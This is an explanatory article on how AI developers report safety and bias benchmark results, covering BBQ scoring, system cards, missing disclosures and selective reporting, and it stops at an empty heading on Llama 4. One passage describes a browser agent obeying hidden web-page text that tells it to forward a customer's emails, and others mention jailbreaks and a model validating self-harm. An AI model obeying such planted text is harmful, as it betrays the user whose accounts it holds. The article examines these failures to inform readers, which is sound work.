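# How reporting safety and ethics benchmark results affects AI developers, regulators and public trust

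## What is a safety or ethics benchmark, and how do its results reach the public?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Capability benchmarks measure how well a model performs useful tasks such as coding or mathematics. Safety and ethics benchmarks measure unwanted behaviour, such as biased or untruthful answers, or how well a model resists attempts to misuse it. AI developers usually run both kinds before they release a model, and they publish some of the scores.

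Once a benchmark result is published, developers may start working to improve the score, since customers and rivals can see it. Regulators may accept it as evidence that a model meets a legal duty. The public may trust the model more, or come to believe that AI is getting safer faster than it is. How much influence a favourable score should have depends on what the test measured and who decided to publish the result.

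### The parts of a benchmark

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission review of about 100 critical studies, divides a benchmark into three parts: a test dataset, which pairs each input with the desired output; a task that the inputs represent; and a metric that summarizes the model's outputs, usually as one number. A good example is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which developers still use five years after its introduction. In *BBQ* (2021), Parrish, Chen and colleagues wrote 325 templates by hand, each based on a stereotype with documented harms, and filled in the names of different groups to produce 58,492 questions.

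Here is an invented item in the same style. The model reads: "A 24-year-old and a 71-year-old started at the call centre on Monday. Who struggled with the new software?" It can choose the 24-year-old, the 71-year-old, or "cannot be determined". The text doesn't settle the question, so the last option is correct. Another version adds a sentence: "The 71-year-old had it working by lunch, while the 24-year-old asked for help all week." The right answer is then the 24-year-old, and a model that picks the 71-year-old has followed the stereotype instead of the text. Both versions also come with the opposite question, "Who picked up the software quickly?", because some models might tend to choose the older person whatever the question.

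Suppose a model answers 200 of the ambiguous questions and picks "cannot be determined" 180 times. Its accuracy is 90%. Of the 20 errors, say 15 fit the stereotype and 5 go against it. The BBQ bias score takes the share of errors that fit, and rescales it so that an even split gives 0 and total one-sidedness gives 1:

$$2 \times \frac{15}{20} - 1 = 0.5$$

For ambiguous questions it then multiplies by the error rate, here 0.1, on the reasoning that a biased answer does more harm if it happens more often. The result is 0.05, or 5%, on a scale from −100% to 100%. (Where the text does supply the answer, the calculation covers every answer that names a person, right or wrong, and skips the multiplication.)

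A quite different model could also score 5%. If it guessed on half of the 200 questions, and 55 of those 100 guesses fit the stereotype, its score would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. This model errs often and almost at random, whereas the first seldom errs but its errors clearly lean toward the stereotype. That is a good reason to read accuracy alongside the bias score, as Parrish and colleagues do. The same questions can also be scored with different metrics. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), a study of small language models, keeps BBQ's questions but replaces accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

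None of the models that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2021 got more than 67.5% of ambiguous questions right, and up to 77% of their errors on those questions matched a stereotype. By comparison, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 got 100% of ambiguous questions right and 89.9% of questions whose answer was in the text. Its bias scores were 0.03% and −0.91% respectively. The negative score means that the model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

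These numbers are very good, but Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero on their test reflects short texts, a few dozen templates per category and stereotypes current in the English-speaking United States, and "should not be taken as proof that the model is unbiased".

### Safety tests, capability tests and red-teaming

A coding benchmark can check whether a program passes its tests, but a safety benchmark needs someone to decide what counts as harm, and experts disagree. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to identify harm within their own field, and that expert labellers needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to agree well enough. The paper also cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks,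 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about their labels. A safety score therefore depends more on human judgment than an arithmetic score does, though both appear as percentages.

Safety and capability benchmarks overlap. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon measure capability, but a high score indicates greater risk. In cybersecurity, a high score can be both good and bad. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among its strongest models yet at cyber tasks, which attracts defenders but also calls for tighter safeguards. Eriksson and colleagues also point to evidence that many safety scores rise with general capability, which makes it possible to present capability gains as safety gains, a practice called safetywashing.

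Red-teaming differs from both sorts of benchmark because people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail, and adjust their approach as they learn. The result is a failure or a count of failures, and finding none may only mean that the search was too short. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on a safety benchmark called AILuminate under ordinary use. When testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, every model they tested did worse.

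### From two pages to two hundred

Most of these scores appear in a document that began as a much shorter "model card". In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) asked developers to release a card of one or two pages with each model. They objected that systematic errors came to light only after release, when the errors had already hurt people. For example, commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who later showed with others that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

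The proposed card had nine sections, running from basic details to caveats. Its core was a set of results broken down by group, so readers could see whether, for instance, a smile detector worked worse for older faces. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the section on unsuitable uses. Mitchell and colleagues wanted policymakers, organisations choosing a product and people affected by a model to read the card, as well as engineers.

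Model cards became widely used, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them. It found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Outsiders had also begun to run standard tests, including BBQ, on many developers' models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).

By 2026 the leading developers were publishing "system cards", which cover the model and also the safeguards and instructions around it. Anthropic's September card has more than 200 pages, on weapons, hacking, deception, the model's own welfare and many other topics. Three of those pages cover BBQ, the part of the card closest to the group-by-group analysis that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

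Even with long cards, the final decision about a model's risks still depends on judgment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads each new card in detail, and his commentary on Anthropic's November card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has 37 entries in its table of contents. He writes that for the most serious risks, Anthropic gathers a mass of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. In his view, this process comes down to "vibes" but mostly yields good decisions.

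### From the test run to the reader

An evaluation is first-party when a developer reports tests of its own model and third-party when anyone else does the testing. Anthropic's BBQ figures are first-party, as are most results in its September card. The evaluations in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* were third-party for the commercial models they covered.

The card omits much of the detail behind a result. In Anthropic's tests of how Claude Fable 5.1 handles suicide and self-harm, the model gave a harmless response to 99.3% of single messages that might signal risk. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately in only 60% of cases, give or take 14 points, when testers reached it through the API (the connection that outside software uses) with no standing instructions. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own consumer site, the figure was 94%. The card does not include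 the conversations, although Anthropic does describe a recurring weakness, the model's tendency to validate self-harm as a way of coping. Developers also decide whether to include a result at all. Stanford HAI finds that nearly all leading developers report capability scores, while reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains sparse".

Scores are also harder to compare over time. Anthropic updated its BBQ software before the September release, so the scores for older models differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Cards can change after publication, so anyone who writes about one on release day may be working from text that is later corrected. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and corrected it two days later, partly to fix model names on charts. In April, it corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publication,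 so that the account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, matched that group's latest report.

The release announcement is far shorter and describes results in phrases rather than tables. In June, Anthropic summed up its alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, by calling the level of misbehaviour "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model, and referred readers to the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) both cover safety after performance and science. In OpenAI's safety overview for its model GPT-6 Astra, the result is a ratio, which doesn't show whether the misbehaviour was common or very rare. Astra drew "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding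 tasks.

Leaderboards, public tables that rank models by score, tend to omit the margin of error, so a higher rank can mean little. In Anthropic's own BBQ tables, Claude Opus 5 beats Mythos 5.1 on ambiguous questions by 0.02% to 0.03%, and Anthropic notes that it highlights the best score without accounting for the margin of error. A leaderboard can also fail to show which model gave the answers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 as a result, and that the handover rate reached 100% on one benchmark.

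News stories can list the kinds of test a model went through instead of the results. Axios reported an Anthropic executive's statement that the company had put Fable 5 through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and outside adversarial testing "to ensure safety". That sentence doesn't include how the model did. Three months later, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) treated safeguards, along with price, as part of what customers want from a release.

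Corporate buyers often get the figures from analysts. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* repeats OpenAI's ratio but cautions in the section heading that the alignment data "cuts both ways". It also changes the "higher-severity" behaviour in OpenAI's overview to "high-severity" flags, a small error that turns a relative term into an absolute one.

Regulators lose information when they compare a score with a threshold. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models the EU AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. That classification is yes or no, so a model just below the threshold gets the same result as one far below it.

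### What can be wrong with a good score

Reporting bias is a systematic difference between the results that people obtain and the results that they publish. For example, if developers shelve every model that fails its safety tests, the published model cards will describe only models that passed, even if every card is complete. One cause of reporting bias is selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish after seeing them, as when a developer runs ten bias tests and publishes only the seven that came out well.

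Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model might score perfectly on BBQ's multiple-choice questions and still write colder job references for women, in which case BBQ would be a poor measure of bias in references. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for raising it. If bonuses depended only on BBQ's ambiguous questions, engineers could raise the score by training a model to answer "cannot be determined" to nearly everything, which would make the model worse.

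A favourable score can thus be accurate, selectively reported or invalid, or several of these at once. Fable 5.1's 99.3% may accurately record how the model answers single messages. Anthropic prints it along with the 60% and the 94%, but a salesperson who quoted it alone would be reporting selectively, and someone who saw only that figure would have no way of knowing that the other two existed. It would also be invalid as evidence of how the model treats someone in distress over a long conversation, because the test stopped after one message.

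## Which safety results do developers publish, and which are missing?

Several groups of researchers have listed results that a developer might publish and counted how many appeared. Their counts vary a lot because they used different lists and searched different documents, but their findings are fairly consistent. Leading developers publish capability scores on tests that their rivals also use. They publish safety results too, but seldom on shared tests, and on some subjects, such as privacy, most release documents contain nothing.

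### Shared tests

The simplest comparison comes from two tables in the responsible-AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Both list the same seven models from 2025, and a tick means that the developer reported a score. One table covers nine capability benchmarks, such as GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). The other covers nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, the Index's term for tests of safety, fairness, truthfulness and the like. Besides BBQ, they include StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model gives in to jailbreaks, and MakeMePay, in which a model tries to talk another one into handing over money. The ticks add up as follows:

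| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability scores and 5 of the 63 possible responsible-AI scores. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with more than two responsible-AI scores. Stanford HAI had already pointed out the gap in the 2024 and 2025 editions of its AI Index.

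The choice of rows explains some of this contrast. The capability tests were already common, and one row accepts any of three versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Safety has no such standard set of tests, so Stanford HAI had to choose which to include, and a developer that preferred a different safety test has a blank in that row. MakeMePay, for example, comes from OpenAI's own collection of tests, but even OpenAI reported no score on it for GPT-5.2. A blank could also mean that the score was published in a document the count did not include.

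Stanford HAI cautions that the blanks don't necessarily mean developers ignore these risks. Developers do run internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests, but they rarely publish the results in a form that allows comparison with other companies. The same is true of newer documents. Anthropic's September 2026 system card still reports BBQ, but its self-harm results come from Anthropic's own tests, and OpenAI's ratio for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's. These results may be informative about each model, but a buyer can't use them to compare the two.

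Outside testing services don't supply the missing results either. According to Stanford HAI, the best-known ones (Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and Arena) mostly rank models on reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images. One reason is that fairness depends heavily on context, so a measure that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a clinic. This reason applies less to refusals of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks, which testers can measure in much the same way for every chatbot. Developers still differ widely in whether and how they report these results.

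### Seven kinds of social impact

A count of named benchmarks misses any developer that uses its own tests. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) instead looked for any evaluation of seven topics, ranging from bias to the treatment of the workers who label data. They read 186 sets of release documents from more than 50 developers, along with 248 later sources, most of them papers and leaderboards by outsiders. They left out tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so their results don't show how well developers report those tests.

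For each topic, the documents received a score from 0 to 3. They got a 0 if they didn't mention the topic. A sentence like "We check our models for bias" earned a 1. "Our model scores 95% on BBQ" earned a 2 because it gives a result but doesn't explain how the developer got it. A 3 required enough detail about the data, method and limits for a reader to understand the test properly or repeat it, which is also the aim of reporting standards such as STREAM. The rules were looser for environmental and financial costs, where a developer could earn a 1 just by naming the chips it used. Two people independently scored the same 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them, so the scoring was reasonably consistent.

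The scale measures only how detailed an account is, so a thorough account gets a 3 even if the test was badly designed or the result was terrible. Reuel and colleagues say they didn't judge whether the tests were sound because most developers had published too little for anyone to do so.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64, but the two averages treat missing results differently. A developer that published nothing about privacy gets a 0 for it, while an outsider who never studied privacy seems to add no entry, so the third-party average covers only tests that someone ran and reported.

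Of the 186 sets of release documents, 125 contained no bias evaluation. The other 61 had an average bias score of about 2.1, calculated from the paper's quarterly averages and model counts. This suggests that developers that report on bias tend to do so in fair detail, and that most of the gap between developers and outsiders comes from developers that don't report on it.

The share of silent developers differs a great deal by topic:

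| Topic | Release documents with no evaluation | Third-party entries found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders have published many results on hate speech because anyone with access to a model can test for it. They have published nothing on what developers paid the people who labelled the data, because testing a model can't reveal that. They also focus on popular models, mostly American and Chinese, so a less popular model may have no results from anyone.

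Average scores across the seven topics also varied by developer. Google had the highest, 1.30, while OpenAI averaged 0.74 and xAI got a 0 on every topic for all three of its models. Anthropic averaged only 0.51, although by 2026 it was publishing cards of more than 200 pages. It scored above 1 on bias and on sensitive content but got zeros for environmental costs and labour, and much of the content of its cards, such as tests on weapons and deception, is outside the seven topics. A low average can therefore reflect which topics a developer prioritises as much as how open it is.

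### Is reporting getting worse?

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias and environmental costs has declined. The evidence is strong for environmental costs, where the average fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.50 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 average covers only four models, but later quarters include many more, and none has an average close to 2.25.

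The trend for bias is less clear. The average score fell from 0.94 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then jumped to 1.09 in the third, its highest level since early 2023. Scores for sensitive content and privacy also rose that quarter. The jump is weak evidence of a trend because only 11 models came out that quarter, and three detailed bias reports in place of three blanks would be enough to produce it. Some of the earlier changes may also reflect only which companies released models.

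Comparing a company with its own past avoids that problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, OPT, LLaMA-1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. However, their search ended in October 2025, and at least one of these declines may have reversed since, as the BBQ results in Anthropic's September 2026 card would surely earn a 2 or a 3.

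### Hard to measure, or unwelcome?

To find out why developers leave topics out, the team interviewed ten people who had worked on evaluations. Five were at companies, two at non-profit organisations, two in academia and one at a civil society group. Some described deliberate choices. One company employee said that bias gets reasonable attention but is not a priority in the current political climate and is "something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another company employee called the environment a touchy subject and said that companies don't want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything".

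Concern for their reputation can also encourage developers to test. An academic explained that companies already consider toxic output when they manage risk, but that bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. This fits the table above, in which developers cover sensitive content more often than any other topic.

Other interviewees described practical obstacles. They said that many of the topics have no good tests, that designing tests takes a long time, and that non-profit developers lack the staff. A developer that wants to publish its carbon emissions may be unable to calculate them, because they depend on where the computers are. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some companies that rent out computing power keep even the rough location of their sites secret.

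Reuel and colleagues use the history of reporting to explain why results are missing. They conclude that the decline in reporting on environmental impact must reflect a change in priorities, since developers used to publish these results and so evidently can. They attribute the long absence of reporting on privacy and labour to a lack of reliable methods.

The argument about environmental costs is convincing, and a footnote in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) supports it. In 2024, the company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions that went into training its model, but in 2025 it didn't, though it presumably still knew how to calculate them.

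The explanation seems too generous for labour. A company, or the contractor it hires, knows how many people labelled its data and what it paid them, so publishing those two numbers would need no new method. The psychological toll of moderating violent content is difficult to measure.

Outsiders produced 465 entries on bias for the same set of models. One academic told the interviewers that bias is so contextual that there are no evaluations for it, and Stanford HAI doubts that a universal fairness score is possible. Developers could still publish at least the kind of results that outsiders did, with the caveats that Parrish and colleagues attach to BBQ.

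The interviews can suggest reasons for the trends but can't show how common each reason is. The team recruited interviewees through its own contacts, and under the interview guide, interviewers were to show charts of the trends before asking what caused them. This invites people to explain a decline even if they hadn't noticed one at their own organisation.

### What the announcements feature

Developers also choose how prominently to publish a result. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied press releases and company blog posts, where developers do most of their advertising. They found that 11 developers mentioned 231 different benchmarks when announcing 139 models in 2025.

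They judged that none of the 231 addresses bias, harm or safety. For example, they found no test of how models portray race and gender, and none of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. The list of categories in their appendix has no entry for safety.

Whether the true figure is zero depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. Stanford HAI counts SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, as a responsible-AI benchmark, and Baack and colleagues rank it eighth in popularity. Their figures imply that 11 of the benchmarks, about 5%, test factual accuracy. Another two deal with health questions, a category they define as covering both safety and accuracy. The share is small even if all 13 are counted as safety benchmarks.

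Baack and colleagues left out system cards because they were studying what developers advertise to the general public. They acknowledge that developers usually keep safety results for the cards, so their finding is evidence about how prominently developers present those results. A reader of the announcement will see mathematics and coding scores but must open a much longer document to find out how the model handles bias.

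In the study, capability testing also looks less like a shared standard than it does in the AI Index. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 of those appeared in the announcement of a single model. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers therefore share a small set of capability benchmarks alongside many one-off tests, but they have no such shared set for safety.

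Newer benchmarks also have a larger share of authors from industry. Across all the benchmarks in the study, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Among the benchmarks that Western developers used, industry's share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for those from 2025. These figures come from one year of announcements, so they compare older and newer benchmarks that were in use at the same time. They don't show the mix of authors in earlier years, and older academic benchmarks may simply have stayed in use longer.

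In 36 cases, a developer scored its own model on a benchmark it had helped create. Just over half of those benchmarks date from 2025, and OpenAI alone featured ten of its own. Developers can have good reasons for doing this, since a new test may cover something that older ones miss, and its questions are less likely to have leaked into training data. But it means the same company wrote the questions, ran the test and decided whether to publish the score.

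### Transparency across whole companies

The broader Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how many of 100 pieces of information they disclose about their training data, computing power, tests, usage policies and effects on society. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. According to the AI Index's summary of the 2025 drop, AI companies "grew less transparent this year".

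The drop from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed three things. They significantly revised the indicators, which had stayed the same between 2023 and 2024. They scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. They also gathered information differently. In 2024, every company sent in a report on its own practices, and many used it to publish information for the first time, on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, some companies sent nothing, and the researchers had to search for information on six of them: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so this change alone would lower the average.

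Comparing each company's score with its earlier one removes the effect of the newcomers, but not of the new indicators. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some of Mistral's fall may come from its missing report, but Meta's can't, because Meta wasn't among the six companies without one. It seems likely that transparency declined at several companies and that 18 points is a poor estimate of the decline.

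The decline is also weak evidence about safety results in particular. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how their models are used and with what effect. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of risks as well as capabilities. This is compatible with the AI Index's nearly empty table because the two studies count different things. A company that describes only its own bioweapons test would get credit for a risk evaluation in the transparency index, but would have a blank next to all nine of Stanford HAI's benchmarks.

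Wan and colleagues found that companies left out information needed to check their results. Companies said little about their methods and rarely gave enough detail for others to repeat a test. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out its answers or had already seen them.

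### Agents built on top of models

Companies increasingly sell agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing the web and filling in forms. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge news release about the project, reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

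Staufer and colleagues didn't count tests of the underlying model in these numbers. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers do publish safety results, so an agent with no safety results listed may still run on a model with a long system card.

There is a good case for counting this way, because even an accurate chat test can't reveal weaknesses that arise from an agent's access to web pages and email. Suppose a model reliably refuses to help with theft when asked in a chat. A company then builds it into a browser agent that can read web pages and use the customer's accounts. One of those pages contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the customer's emails, and the agent obeys. According to the University of Cambridge release, security researchers found that malicious content on a web page could hijack a browser agent. Yet developers had documented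 weaknesses of this kind for only two of the 30 agents.

Developers disclosed the least about the safety of the agents that act most independently. Safety information was missing from 64% of the entries on browser agents, compared with 43% for chat agents. Developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and ran no tests, so they can't say which agents are unsafe. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23% responded at all, and the team received substantive comments on only four of the agents. If the researchers had overlooked results that many companies had published, more companies would probably have objected, though some may have ignored the academic survey because they had little to gain from replying.

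### What a blank can mean

Developers may leave a result out of a system card for reasons other than a bad score. Suppose three developers all omit the bias benchmark BBQ. The first never ran it. The second ran it and got nearly everything right, but left it out because the test no longer separates good models from very good ones. The third left it out because its score was embarrassing. Only the third has hidden anything, but readers can't tell from the cards which developer that is.

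Developers could clear this up by stating which tests they didn't run. Reuel and colleagues had a rule for scoring such statements but never came across one. Staufer and colleagues faced the same difficulty with agents, and recorded "none found" when they saw no information and "none" when they had confirmed that something didn't exist.

Developers publish some results long after releasing a model, so a count taken on release day would treat them as missing. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results 18 months later. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large also appeared six to 18 months after release. The delay still matters because many customers will have chosen a model before the results appear.

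This evidence doesn't rule out that developers hide bad results. The interviewee who said that companies avoid reporting on the environment so as not to look bad was describing concealment, or at least a decision not to find out. But that is one person's account of one topic, and no interviewee quoted in the paper describes a specific bad score that a company withheld.

Independent tests of the same models would provide better evidence. If models whose developers didn't report on bias scored worse on these tests for bias than models whose developers did report on it, that would suggest that the developers who didn't report were hiding poor results. Reuel and colleagues have already matched developers' reports with outside tests for many models, but their data can't settle the question because they recorded how fully each source described its tests, not how well the models did.

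## How does selective reporting inflate results in machine learning?

Selective reporting can make a model look better than it is even when every published number is accurate. A developer can test ten versions of a model and publish the best score, or run twenty benchmarks and feature the one that improved. It can also compare its model with a weak rival, choose the prompt or scoring method that gives the best score, or omit whatever failed. Researchers have documented several of these practices in machine learning, but nearly all of their evidence comes from capability results.

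### A field where someone kept the failures

Measuring reporting bias requires the unpublished results, which outsiders rarely see. Antidepressant trials are an exception. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application for approval. They must also state in advance how they will analyse it, and hand over the results even if the drug does no better than a placebo. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs with what had appeared in medical journals.

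The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Journals published only 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. Of the 36 trials with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published and 11 appeared in articles that, in the opinion of Turner and colleagues, made them look positive. They report that nine of those 11 articles left out the main result the company had named in advance, and the other two gave more prominence to a different result.

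The journals also overstated the drugs' benefit by about a third. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs beat placebo in both sets of results, so the bias exaggerated a real effect. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing articles or journals had rejected them.

A later study, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer drugs and traced what happened to all 52 trials with unfavourable results. Only 25 were published in a journal. Ten of those were reported as positive, and another five had a summary concluding that the treatment worked, so a reader would have recognised only ten of the 52 as failures.

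The bias has since shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the original comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that journals had accurately reported 7 of 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for the older drugs. The inflation of the average benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations. The number of trials is small, but the results suggest that reporting habits can change.

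No AI regulator has a comparable file of everything developers tested. Machine learning researchers therefore have to rely on arithmetic, their own experiments and suspicious patterns in other people's published results.

### The best of ten variants

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model that are all equally safe. In the long run, each would refuse 90% of harmful requests. The developer tests every variant on 200 prompts, and luck moves each score up or down a little. The standard error, which is the typical size of this random movement, is

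$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best of the ten variants will therefore score about 93.3% on average. (The normal distribution is an approximation here, and the exact calculation gives 93.1%.) If the developer then tested the winner on 200 new prompts, its score would on average drop back to 90%.

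A three-point gain makes the share of harmful requests that get through appear to fall from 10% to less than 7%. If a rival tested just one equally safe model, once, and published the result, its model would seem to fail about 50% more often.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent of each other and that the variants' scores are too. Real variants of a model tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the advantage of reporting the best one smaller. If the correlation between any two variants' scores were 0.5, the best of ten would average about 92.3%. If all ten gave identical answers, there would be no advantage. A longer test also reduces the advantage. With 2,000 prompts and independent variants, the best of ten would average 91.0%.

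Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied programs that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep whichever version scores best. With only 16 test items, the gain measured on those items was on average 10.8 points higher than the gain on 300 items the program hadn't used. The error shrank as the tests got longer. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that reporting the winning score from the selection produced a consistent upward bias across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

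The winner's curse can arise even when every score is public, because readers look at the top of the table. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), when models are equally good, scores near the top of a leaderboard tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. The paper examines SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark on which 173 models had attempted 500 tasks and two shared the lead with 79.2%. If the tasks are independent, the standard error at that level is about 1.8 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and luck may have contributed to some of those records.

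### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence that companies choose among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some companies could test several unreleased variants at once without having to publish all the scores. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants in early 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the same period. They found none from academic labs.

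To test how much luck could affect scores, the team submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

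LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It argues that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary statistical noise because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company that submits many variants and keeps the best one benefits from that noise. LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says any developer may test as many variants as LMArena's system can handle, and that it helped Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work, evaluate nine unreleased models in 2025.

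The two sides disagree most about how much a company can gain. Singh and colleagues summarise their simulation as showing a gain of roughly 100 points from ten variants, but later give a figure of roughly 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objects that the team arbitrarily chose the spread between variants, and that this choice determines the result. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in.

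LMArena has the stronger argument. The paper's two figures are hard to reconcile, and when variants really differ, part of any gain from choosing among them comes from picking a better model, which is useful to customers. New votes also help, because the luck that got a model chosen doesn't affect them. Another 3,000 votes on the chosen model would roughly halve an 11-point boost. Most safety benchmarks can't be corrected this way, because the developer runs a fixed set of prompts before release and publishes the result.

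However, the reply doesn't resolve the complaint about hidden scores. In its first public response, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address companies that submit dozens of models, pick the one that scores highest and leave the other scores unpublished. LMArena has since promised to mark a released model's score as "provisional" if the company tested more than ten models in parallel before release. The label will stay until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes.

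### The Llama 4 episode

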